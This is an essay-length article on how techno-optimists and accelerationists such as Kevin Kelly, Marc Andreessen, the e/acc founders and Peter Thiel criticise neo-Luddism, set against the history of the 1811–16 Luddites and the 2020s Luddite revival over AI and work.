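# Techno-optimist and accelerationist criticism of neo-Luddism

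## The Luddites and the people who now claim their name

Neo-Luddism is modern opposition to some or all new technology by people who accept the name "Luddite" or are given it by others. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over wages, quality and the customs of their trades. Neo-Luddism's main critics are techno-optimists and accelerationists. Techno-optimists believe that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it solves most problems, including those it causes. Accelerationists believe that people should deliberately speed up technological development. Both groups tend to treat the Luddites' defeat as evidence that resisting machines is futile. Many people who now call themselves Luddites reply that these critics have the history wrong.

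### Frames, shears and looms

The trouble began in the villages around Nottingham, where framework knitters made stockings on knitting frames, a machine already two centuries old. In February and early March 1811, the historian Carl Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters at Arnold broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of the frames, which disabled them without wrecking them. The knitters left the wires in local churches as security for their employers' good behaviour, but the employers did not give way. On 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain to the hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work. Magistrates dispersed the crowd, and that night some of the knitters destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold.

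The Luddite knitters wanted fair piece rates, payment in cash instead of goods, and an end to "cut-ups", which were cheap stockings cut from a wide piece of knitted fabric and sewn together. A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece, without a seam. Binfield (2004) explains in *Writings of the Luddites*, an edition of the movement's letters and proclamations, that employers used new wide frames to make cut-ups in quantity, often with "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. When a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell in November 1811, it smashed every wide frame and left the standard frames alone. Griffin notes that by the end of the month, knitters were also breaking some standard frames whose owners paid reduced wages or put women to work on them.

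In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which required less skill to do the same job and, according to Binfield, did it less well. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms in factories, often during food riots. The worst violence was in Yorkshire. In April 1812 the defenders of William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove off an attack in which two Luddites died. Croppers then assassinated another mill owner, William Horsfall, and bands began raiding houses for arms.

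The Luddites signed their threats as Ned Ludd, General Ludd or King Ludd, after an apprentice who supposedly took a hammer to his frame near Leicester. Binfield told NPR, for *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (June 2026), that the movement had no leader and that a mysterious one made the letters more menacing. The letters were conservative in tone. Their writers appealed to religion, community and custom, much as writers of threatening letters had for fifty years, and wanted old protections back. Parliament had repealed the apprenticeship rules for the woollen trades in 1809, and petitions against the change, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures, had failed.

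The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808, according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952). In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham offered £2,000 in rewards for informers, and in January 1813 the authorities executed George Mellor and other Yorkshire Luddites. The movement faded partly because of this repression, but Binfield also credits some concessions on wages, a fall in food prices and the end of the Orders in Council, wartime trade restrictions that had shut the textile industry out of foreign markets. Binfield takes this as evidence that machinery alone was never the main cause.

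### Bargaining by riot

Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, wrote that essay against colleagues who still described Luddism as a pointless frenzy. He distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking. In the more common kind, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers broke machines, old or new, to force an employer to accept their terms. They had no particular objection to the machines.

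Frame-breaking suited the way the knitters worked. They were scattered across villages in small groups, with no strike fund, and a hosier could easily find someone hungrier to take over a striker's frame. Breaking the frame kept work stopped because no replacement could use it. Most hosiers owned the frames and rented them out. The town clerk of Nottingham explained in 1814 that this gave firms "entire control of their workmen", and that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way of coercing the firms.

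Hobsbawm's other kind of machine-breaking came from hostility to labour-saving machines, which he thought was real but weaker and more selective than legend has it. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and broke the larger ones that only a factory could use. Hobsbawm also disputed that machine-breaking always failed. It could not stop industrial capitalism, but Wiltshire shearmen delayed the machines in their district after 1802, and threshing machines did not return on nearly the same scale after farm labourers smashed them in 1830.

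This reading did little to improve the word's reputation. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and the best-known of today's self-described Luddites, told NPR that prosecutors cast the Luddites as misguided vandals from the start and that business interests later found the label useful. According to Books & Culture, "Luddite" stayed on the fringes of common usage for some 180 years as a term for an irrational and violent fear of machines. It has since softened into a joking term for people who cannot unmute themselves on a video call.

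### Glendinning, Sale and the 1990s

The first people to seriously reclaim the name wanted much more than the knitters had. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) in the Utne Reader, an American magazine, and The Anarchist Library reprints it. Glendinning set out three principles. First, neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but they oppose fundamentally destructive technologies and the belief that technological development is the key to social progress. Second, all technologies are political, because their makers build them to serve particular interests. Third, a purely personal view of technology is too narrow. Someone who could not live without a word processor, for example, is overlooking the poisoned workers in electronics plants and the power that databases give to corporations.

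Glendinning then set out a programme that called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, as well as television. In their place, the manifesto proposed community solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools simple enough for their users to understand and, ideally, to design. This programme is hard to reconcile with the first principle, since a society without computers or synthetic chemicals would have to give up most of modern industry. Glendinning said as much by asking for a new worldview and dismissing regulation alone as insufficient. In *a book-blog mired in irony*, Glendinning (2012) remembered the years before digital connection as more rooted and more embodied.

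Kirkpatrick Sale's book *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) went further. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics who sympathises with the Luddites but found Sale a poor advocate for them, summarises Sale's view as the belief that humanity was doomed unless it learned to live simply. Sale made a bet on the subject with the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* reports that he admitted to sharing "a great many views" with the Unabomber. Binfield recommends the book only "cautiously", arguing that Sale turned Luddism into a general resistance to technology. Sale's position is anti-civilisation neo-Luddism, the view that people must abandon industrial society as a whole or that it will collapse. Glendinning's position is close to Sale's, though the manifesto ends with the hope of a "sustainable future" with machines of a different kind.

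The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, doubted that neo-Luddites would have enjoyed meeting the original Luddites they admire. He thought the men of 1811 would have settled for a living wage and some job security. The physicist Robert Park (2007), who was less sympathetic to neo-Luddism, drew the same contrast in his review of Steven Jones's *Against Technology*, arguing that neo-Luddites are usually motivated by ideology and rarely by job security.

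### The revival

Since about 2020 a different group of writers has claimed the name, and job security is one of their main subjects. Gavin Mueller, a scholar of digital media, published *Breaking Things at Work*. Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist, argued for Luddism in *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, published by Monash Lens in 2021. Merchant's history of the movement, *Blood in the Machine*, came out in 2023. These writers see Luddism as a fight over who controls technology and who gains from it.

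Sadowski argues that the machines were too old for novelty to explain the revolt. Clothiers had used the gig mill, one of the Luddites' targets, for more than a century, and the power loom for decades. But owners had begun using the machines to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones and to speed up the rest.

Merchant extends this to the present, arguing that a machine's capability matters less than what an employer can do with it. Talking to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he described managers using AI to justify layoffs, to reclassify skilled translation as lower-paid checking work, and to threaten workers who might ask for a raise. RIT's *There's no shame being Luddite* uses the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike to show how a machine that does a job poorly can still lower the pay for it. The writers expected that AI scripts would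 be bad and that studios would have to call them in anyway, but a studio that already had a bad script could pay them a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for an original.

Merchant told NPR that "the real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people." The revivalists argue that if an employer chooses the machine and keeps the gain while someone else bears the cost, resistance is a reasonable response by people with no other say. The Luddites could not legally form unions, and Parliament had ignored their petitions. The revivalists want to give people that say, and Sadowski proposes democratic control over technology, with antitrust action against the largest firms and public institutions that manage data as a collective good.

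They are less settled on whether better owners would be enough. Mueller describes a habit among Marxists of treating technology as neutral at worst, so that everything depends on whether labour or capital controls it. The Luddites argued about this too. *Justice, death or revenge* (Floreani, 2023) retells a scene from Merchant's book in which John Booth, a young apprentice, suggests that machinery might be a blessing in a society organised differently. Mellor answers "If! If! If!" and asks what use such sermons are to starving men.

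The revivalists say less about the people who bought the cheap stockings. William Cobbett, the leading radical journalist of the time, raised a version of this objection in an 1816 letter to the Luddites that Griffin quotes. He argued that employers would use the wages they saved to hire labour elsewhere, and that total output would rise. By the early 1830s Cobbett had changed his mind, at least on threshing machines, and asked whether it was not better for a parish's labourers to do the threshing. Hobsbawm notes that the economist David Ricardo thought the workers' fear of machines was well founded. One of the main disputes between the revivalists and the accelerationists is still whether later wage gains made up for the early losses.

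### What the historians would correct

Karpf calls Merchant's account uncontroversial among specialists, and broadly it is, but popular versions simplify the record. The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011) quotes the journalist Richard Conniff as saying that Luddites attacked only manufacturers who used machines deceitfully. This fairly describes the raid on Hollingworth's house, but knitters also broke standard frames because women were working them, and Luddites carried out arms raids in Yorkshire. The skilled men the revivalists admire were defending their trade against women and unapprenticed workers as well as their employers.

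The claim that Luddites did not oppose technology also holds better in some counties than in others. Hobsbawm made it most firmly about the East Midlands, where the knitters went on using frames and wanted better terms. The croppers, however, wanted to get rid of a machine that did their work. Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian writing for Project Syndicate (2014), goes further and argues that the Luddites blamed the machines themselves for their misfortune. Merchant's picture of independent artisans resisting the factory has a similar problem. The factory was the issue around Manchester, but the frames around Nottingham stood mostly in cottages and small workshops, and the town clerk's letter suggests that the knitters who rented them were already not very independent.

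Binfield objects to using the word outside its own period, whether as an insult or as a banner, and thinks doing so shows ignorance of the history. Hunger and lost export markets did more harm to the textile workers than machines did, and machines were the easiest target. This objection is stricter than it needs to be, since people borrow names from history all the time and the case for giving workers a say over AI does not depend on what happened at Bulwell. But it does weaken the argument of anyone, on either side, who cites the Luddites as proof.

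### The word in 2026

As an insult, "Luddite" is now used mostly against people worried about AI. NPR reported in June that David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, had called the idea of AI destroying jobs "a Luddite idea" on the podcast *All-In*. Friedberg was describing a forecast, and in that sense the word would fit even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had speculated a year earlier that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as Nichols (2026) points out in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*.

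Others use "Luddite" against people who want to slow the construction of data centres. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up", the *Washington Post* wrote that such a ban "would make the Luddites look good". The columnist David Harsanyi (2026) applied the word to opponents of data centres in general, under the headline *Luddites, Deploying Junk Science and Scaremongering, Are Winning the Debate*. Sanders answered, "I am not a Luddite." Salon reported that Senator Chris Murphy made the same denial in May, in a speech urging Wesleyan University's graduates to resist efficiency. Both senators were making an argument close to Merchant's.

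Some younger people now call themselves Luddites. According to *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", and a group of young New Yorkers calls itself the Luddite Club. Students on other campuses have formed similar clubs, and in June anonymous activists in New York City began "The Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. Many of these students are giving up their smartphones, mainly out of concern for their mental health. This personal abstention has little to do with wages or dismantling industry. Karpf, reviewing Merchant's book three years earlier, had described the revivalist position differently: "You don't have to reject technology to be a Luddite."

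## Kevin Kelly's case that neo-Luddites romanticise the past

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, has made one of the most detailed criticisms of anti-civilisation neo-Luddism. The investor Marc Andreessen later listed him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Kelly thinks people like Sale romanticise life before industry and ignore what most people do when they have a choice. He began making this case in 1995 with an interview and a bet.

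### The bet on collapse

Utne Reader reported that Sale took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage at one of the magazine's forums in January 1995. His book *Rebels Against the Future* came out that spring. In a passage in Elon University's database of predictions, Sale wrote that industrial civilisation would "crumble of its own accumulated excesses and instabilities" within a few decades if resistance did not bring it down.

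Kelly interviewed Sale for *Wired* at Sale's New York apartment. According to Books & Culture, Kelly opened by asking what the Luddites had accomplished apart from arson and vandalism. Karpf writes in *The two bets* that he has read every interview Kelly did for *Wired* and that this is the only one with a combative question. Kelly wanted a date for the collapse, and Sale had never thought of one. Sale recalled in *2020* (2019), a CounterPunch article, that he blurted out "2020" because it had "a nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed far away.

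Sale said collapse would combine three disasters. The first was an economic crisis that would make the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless, with a depression many times worse than that of the 1930s. The second was a revolt of the poor against the rich, both within countries and between them. The third was a set of environmental catastrophes on the scale of Australia becoming unlivable because of the ozone hole, or most of Africa because of new diseases. Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three, and Sale wrote a cheque of his own. According to the record at Elon University, Kelly said that, money aside, he really hoped he was right, and Sale replied that he hoped so too.

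They left the decision to William Patrick, who had edited books by both men. Patrick ruled on the last day of 2020, and Kelly (2021) published the ruling in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick gave the economic round to Kelly because the Dow had reached 30,000 and the leading currencies were sound even in a pandemic. He gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the warmest year on record as "at least 'close to'" global disaster. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, whose prediction was supported by the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the unrest in America and Europe, but weakened by the growing middle class in China and India.

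Sale was therefore ahead on two of the three conditions, but Patrick took the word "convergence" to mean that Sale needed all three. Patrick wrote that Kelly won, "but it's a squeaker". Rad Geek (2021), a blogger otherwise fond of Sale, thought even this was too kind to him. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* pointed out that more than 1.3 billion people were living in Africa and over 25 million in Australia, so neither was literally unlivable.

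Sale told *Wired*, "I cannot accept that I lost," and argued that the trend of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. Kelly called him a cad and offered a second bet, double or nothing, that the world would be nowhere near collapse in 2045. Sale did not accept. Karpf reports that Sale admitted defeat about a year later and agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, an organisation Kelly is involved in that promotes long-term thinking.

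The bet tested whether Sale's forecast would come true by a set date, and it did not. Sale had acknowledged in November 2019 that "the collapse hasn't come yet". The failure counts against anti-civilisation neo-Luddism, because people who expect industrial society to destroy itself soon have less reason to try to reform it. But a bet about currency collapse could not test whether technology had made life better since 1995. Karpf would have preferred to ask which way the world had moved, and he thinks it moved towards Sale's predictions on inequality, social instability and environmental damage. Rad Geek answers that global poverty and global inequality both fell over the period.

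Kelly says he won because Sale "misjudged our capacity to deal with" problems, though he thinks Sale judged the problems fairly well. His main example is Covid-19, which he agreed to count as an environmental disaster. Billions of people changed their behaviour at once, and scientists produced remedies in less than a year. The ozone hole, which Sale cited, is an equally good example, but it supports techno-optimism less because it shows that the capacity Kelly was betting on includes the ability to give up a technology. As Karpf notes, governments dealt with the hole through a treaty that restricted the chemicals that caused it.

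### What Kelly concedes to Kaczynski

Kelly answered the neo-Luddites more fully in *What Technology Wants* (2010), a book about what he calls the technium, meaning all technology taken as one self-reinforcing system with tendencies of its own. He had tried out parts of the argument on his blog, The Technium, in essays such as *The Unabomber Was Right*.

Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a former mathematician who lived in a cabin in Montana and sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology. He killed three people and injured 23, and used the attacks to get a 35,000-word manifesto into national newspapers in 1995. Kaczynski argued that technology is a single system that changes human behaviour to meet its own needs. He believed that people cannot keep its good parts and discard the bad, and that any attempt at reform only makes the system stronger. He concluded that revolutionaries'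 only goal should be to destroy it.

Kelly condemns Kaczynski's murders but accepts much of his analysis. He agrees that the technium grows partly by its own logic, "outside of human desire", and that a technology can start out optional and become required. Sewage treatment, vaccination and traffic lights were once voluntary, and governments now enforce them. Cars become harder to do without as more people drive. Kelly even finds it "hard to argue against" Kaczynski's prediction that people will hand one decision after another to machines until they depend on them too much to switch them off.

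Kaczynski believed that technology reduces freedom. Kelly replies that each new technology closes off some options but opens more. In his cabin, Kaczynski could do as he liked at any hour but had very little to do, which Kelly describes as being free to hoe the potatoes whenever you want. Kelly contrasts this with his own life, in which he can hear a mathematician lecture one day and walk in Death Valley the next. He also remarks that Kaczynski's prison cell was larger and warmer than the cabin and had a better library.

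Kelly cites migration as evidence that other people agree with him, since billions have left places much like Kaczynski's cabin for cities. He writes that a clever child in the hills of Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia will do almost anything to get out, knowing that this means leaving behind family, clean air and the support of a village. C. P. Snow, the British physicist and novelist, had made a similar point about factories half a century earlier. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, meaning that people's choices show what they want. Kelly had also relied on it in the 1995 interview. In another extract kept by Elon University, he predicted that "people will choose technology and civilization" and leave the Luddites behind.

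Migration is good evidence that many people prefer the city to the village as it is now. It is weaker evidence about their attitude to technology, since migrants are also looking for wages and schools, and they don't have the option of a village with a clinic and a decent income. People who stay may also lose what they had. Kaczynski told an interviewer that he turned to revenge in 1983, after hiking for two days to a favourite plateau and finding a road through the middle of it. Kelly retells this story with sympathy and adds that Native American tribes had retreated to remote areas as European settlers advanced.

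Reviewers of the book accused Kelly of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. This is a serious objection to his argument about choice. If the technium pushes people in directions they did not choose, their going there is weak evidence that they wanted to. Yet Kelly treats "our continued embrace of more technology" as proof that people have weighed the drawbacks and found them worth accepting. He considers whether the system has brainwashed everyone, but says he would take this possibility more seriously if anti-civilisation writers could describe something better.

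### Romanticism, hypocrisy and violence

Kelly read the anti-civilisation literature to find out what was supposed to follow the collapse of civilisation. He found very little about life afterwards, though much about toppling power lines. The *Green Anarchy Primer*, which he quotes, portrays the time before civilisation as one of ample leisure, good health and no organised violence. Derrick Jensen, another anti-civilisation writer, declined to propose an alternative because, he argued, tribal life had already worked for tens of thousands of years. Kelly answers that people do not build what they cannot imagine, and that hardly anyone can imagine wanting to live that way.

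This is a fair criticism of the *Primer*, but not of every neo-Luddite. Glendinning's manifesto did describe an alternative, but it was vague about how many people such a society could feed, and Kelly's most damaging argument is about food. Modern farming depends on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, so the end of industry would kill billions, city-dwellers first. Kaczynski accepted this, saying after his arrest that anyone who works for the collapse is "in effect" killing a lot of people, and he complained that other radicals had not faced up to it. I know of no good answer to this for someone who wants to hasten the collapse. Sale is more ambiguous, because he hoped he was wrong about the collapse but also wrote that it might leave room for "alternative societies to arise".

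Kelly also accuses these writers of hypocrisy. As far as he could tell, every self-described anarcho-primitivist wrote on a fast computer and lived much as he did, and Sale attacked industrial civilisation from a brownstone in Manhattan. Even Kaczynski bought his boots, buckets and much of his food, and cycled into town to rent a car for trips to the supermarket. These examples suggest that living without industry is harder than its admirers claim, but they don't show that the writers are insincere. Kelly has already agreed that people end up having to use technologies they once could have refused, and a writer who wants readers in a society that runs on computers will probably need one.

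Other critics object to the choice of Kaczynski as the neo-Luddites' representative. Kelly did not invent the connection, since Sale had admitted to agreeing with much of the manifesto, and Glendinning recalled that the Unabomber's notoriety brought Sale's history book far more attention. But Kaczynski is a particularly bad stand-in for the Luddite revival, because he thought reform was worse than useless and would help the system survive, while Merchant and Sadowski want reform. Violence against AI targets in 2026 revived the association, but the same objection applies, since people who want a union to have a say over software at work do not share a programme with those who turn to violence.

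### How the Amish decide

Kelly's favourite example of people who refuse technology is the Amish, a group of Christian farming communities. He first saw their farms on a 5,000-mile bicycle trip across America, as Newport recounts in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, and went back several times. In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, the basis for a chapter of the book, he argues that they don't deserve their reputation as Luddites.

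Kelly visited a furniture workshop with no mains electricity, where a diesel engine powered the saws and sanders with compressed air delivered through pipes. Craftsmen also convert blenders and sewing machines to run on compressed air, which is called "Amish electricity". A strict Mennonite family kept a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine behind the stable, and their fourteen-year-old daughter ran it to make parts for neighbours who live off the grid. Many Amish farmers also plant genetically modified corn because it resists an insect that topples the stalks. This lets them keep using old harvesting equipment instead of going into debt for a modern harvester.

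These choices can look arbitrary, but they follow from the Amish's aims of strengthening family and community and staying separate from the outside world. Early in the twentieth century they noticed that people with cars drove to other towns to shop and stopped visiting neighbours. Many groups therefore banned owning cars but let members ride in them. New devices go through a trial. An enthusiast asks the bishop for permission to use one, and the bishop agrees on condition that the enthusiast will give it up if it harms others. Everyone then watches what happens. Credit cards failed their trial when farmers ran up debts that their families had to help repay. Mobile phones were still on trial when Kelly wrote, ten years after *Wired* had first reported on the question.

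Kelly admires the Amish for judging by experience, knowing what they are judging for, and deciding as a group. He estimates that they adopt new things about fifty years after everyone else, by which time the drawbacks are clear and the price has dropped. But he does not offer them as a general model. On whether the method could work for other people, he writes, "I don't know. It has not really been tried yet." Most people are good at trying things and can give them up as individuals, but they have no practice at what he calls "social relinquishing", in which a community gives something up together and its members support one another in doing without it. The Amish have bishops and a shared religion to make this possible. They also rely on outsiders to drive them to work in vans.

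The literary scholar Alan Jacobs has criticised Kelly for neglecting the Kentucky farmer and essayist Wendell Berry. In a 1987 essay explaining why he would not buy a computer, Berry wrote that a new tool should, among other things, cost less than the one it replaces, do clearly better work, use less energy, and not disrupt anything good that already exists, including family and community ties. The last test is very close to the Amish one, but people can apply it without joining a church. Berry farmed and wrote by his own rules, which makes it harder for Kelly to say that critics of technology have no livable alternative. But unlike an Amish ban, Berry's refusal to buy a computer did not stop his neighbours from buying one.

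### Adoption and consent

That difference between refusing alone and refusing together weakens Kelly's use of revealed preference. Economists usually measure what a free product is worth by asking how much money someone would need to give it up. If students demand payment to leave Instagram, the standard conclusion is that Instagram makes them better off, but the amount they name is for leaving while everyone else stays.

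Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested what happens without that assumption. In experiments on TikTok and Instagram, they gave college students real incentives to answer truthfully and compared the payment students wanted for quitting alone with the value they placed on everyone quitting together. Students wanted money to leave by themselves, so by the standard measure the platforms benefited them. But when the economists included each platform's effect on non-users, the benefit turned into a loss. On balance, students would have given up money for the whole group to be off the platform.

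The two answers are consistent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a student is $20 worse off when everyone on campus uses Instagram than when nobody does, because the app takes up their evenings. If they were the only one not using it, they would miss the invitations and the jokes, and would be $70 worse off than if nobody used it. The student will therefore demand $50 to quit alone, the difference between the two losses, but will pay up to $20 for everyone to quit. The $50 compensates the student for being left out, rather than measuring how much they like the app.

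Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a "participation trap" that people could escape by leaving together. In this account, each student makes a sensible choice given what the others do, without being brainwashed, yet many of them dislike the result. Kelly leaves out this possibility when he asks whether people have been fooled or have freely decided that technology is worth it.

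The finding is narrow. In their policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe the trap as existing at least among the college students in their experiment, and students on a campus have unusually strong reasons to use the platforms their friends use. The argument also does not apply to every technology. Refrigerators and antibiotics are useful whether or not other people use them. The argument applies best where other people's adoption makes life worse for anyone who abstains. Kelly's example of the car may qualify, since shops and jobs move to where drivers can reach them. Migration might too, if a village loses its school and its young people as others leave, but the experiment did not test that.

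None of this helps Sale, who needed industrial society to fail as a whole, but it does help people who want a way to decide together about particular technologies. It shows that the number of people using a technology can be a misleading measure of what they want. The Amish have a procedure for finding out what users want, while the students in the experiment had only the one the economists gave them.

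## Andreessen and the accelerationists: slowing technology as the enemy

Kevin Kelly thinks the advance of the technium is close to inevitable and that neo-Luddites are therefore mostly wasting their time. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, fears that they might win. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) honoured Kelly as a patron saint but warned that "bad ideas" had "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission and would be used against fusion next.

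If politics can stop a technology, people have some choice about which technologies they get. Andreessen and writers in the Luddite revival agree on this, but they disagree about who should choose.

### Why slowing technology costs lives

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that people in a stagnant society end up fighting over what they already have. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. But populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". He adds that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems technology has caused, and gives the Green Revolution and vaccines as examples.

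Andreessen argues that markets then spread the benefits. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. If that is right, someone who blocks a new product mostly hurts its would-be users. Andreessen therefore calls for accelerationism. He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing those deaths "is a form of murder".

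Delay does have victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator who criticised the manifesto, agrees with this part of it. He blames 1970s activists for regulation that made nuclear power uneconomic, and thinks the air would be much cleaner if they had lost.

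The murder charge assumes that the blocked technology would have saved more people than it killed, which the two sides often dispute. By the same reasoning, accelerationists would be guilty of any deaths from a product released too early. Few people would call doctors murderers for running drug trials, even though some patients die while a drug is being tested.

### Bad ideas and the people who hold them

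Andreessen mentions Luddites only once, when he writes that the upward spiral of markets and technology has run for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He doesn't explain which Luddites he means. He says his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". They include stagnation, central planning, monopolies, de-growth (the planned shrinking of rich economies) and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should restrain a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

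The charge of being against progress fits anti-civilisation neo-Luddites such as Sale well, and Glendinning nearly as well, but it fits the Luddite revival badly. Sadowski's call for democratic control over technology might fall under "collectivism" or "socialism", which are also on Andreessen's list of enemies, but he wants antitrust action against the largest technology firms, and Andreessen's list includes monopolies too. Most of Andreessen's other targets are even further from Luddism. For example, risk managers and trust-and-safety teams, who deal with abuse on online platforms, usually work for technology companies.

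Andreessen soon turns from his opponents' ideas to their psychology. He attributes their views to *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a bitterness that distorts people's values, and offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". Some critics of technology may well be bitter. But if a translator complains about now getting a lower rate for checking a machine's work, the translator's mood has no bearing on whether that complaint about pay is true.

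### From thermodynamics to a duty to grow

The first two names on Andreessen's list of patron saints are the online handles of founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, and they call anyone who wants to slow technology a "decel", short for "decelerationist". The label covers both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want an audit before a government agency buys software.

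In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's aims from physics. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. On their account, matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.

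The founders of effective accelerationism argue that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. In their account, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence helps living things find new resources. Companies and states do it on a larger scale, so the founders regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the growth of civilisation. They argue that regulators see too little of this system to steer it, and that their rules suppress the variety it needs to adapt. They therefore want people to follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

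The physics supports less than this. The founders rely on a family of theorems that compare the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. In simplified form:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run in reverse, which is why smoke does not turn back into wood. But the equation does not imply that the process that produces the most entropy is the most likely to happen. A log can sit in a shed for decades without burning if nothing sets it alight.

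Even if the physics were right, it would not create a duty. A commenter on the founders' text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nutrients and still have given no reason to let her die. To get from physics to what people should do, the founders need a further premise, that more intelligence and energy use are good. They could argue for that premise directly, as Andreessen does when he says that growth makes people better off, but then they would not need the thermodynamics.

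The founders of e/acc and Andreessen also disagree about whom growth is for. Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of its members, including Beff, call themselves post-humanists. Someone who accepts Andreessen's manifesto because technology has made human lives longer and richer has no reason to accept e/acc's position.

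### Peter Thiel's Luddite Antichrist

In September 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, began a series of four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to recordings quoted by SpaceDaily, he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." He meant Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that he has repeatedly described Thunberg as one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

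Thiel's theological argument is also political. The New World quotes him as saying in an interview earlier in 2025 that the default political solution to existential risks is "one-world governance". He fears that someone could win support for a worldwide totalitarian state by talking constantly about climate change, AI and nuclear war. Reason (2025), in a sympathetic account of the lectures, calls this link between the Antichrist and world government "unmistakably libertarian".

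Fear of world government is a reasonable objection to some plans for AI, because a worldwide halt would need someone to enforce it, and people could misuse that power. But Thunberg wants to cut emissions and Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI, and neither goal amounts to stopping all science. The objection also does not apply to either main kind of neo-Luddite. Merchant wants workers to have more say over their employers' machines, and Sale predicted an industrial collapse, which would make a world government hard to run.

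Fortune reported in July 2026 that Thiel had given the lectures again near the Vatican in March and co-written a second essay on the subject for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about the manifesto, on New Year's Day 2026. David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, used "Luddite" more mildly, to describe a prediction about jobs, in remarks NPR quoted in June.

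### Whether technology is a dial

James Pethokoukis, who had published his own techno-optimist book two weeks before the manifesto appeared, thought its critics did not understand how countries become rich. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, Pethokoukis (2023) replied to a *Gizmodo* writer who had dismissed Andreessen's claims about productivity as "bad libertarian economics". He pointed out that the claims appear in economics textbooks. If a firm keeps adding machines or workers of the same kind, each one eventually adds less output than the last, so long-run growth has to come from better technology. He also quoted Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian, as saying that productivity "isn't everything, but in the long run, it's almost everything".

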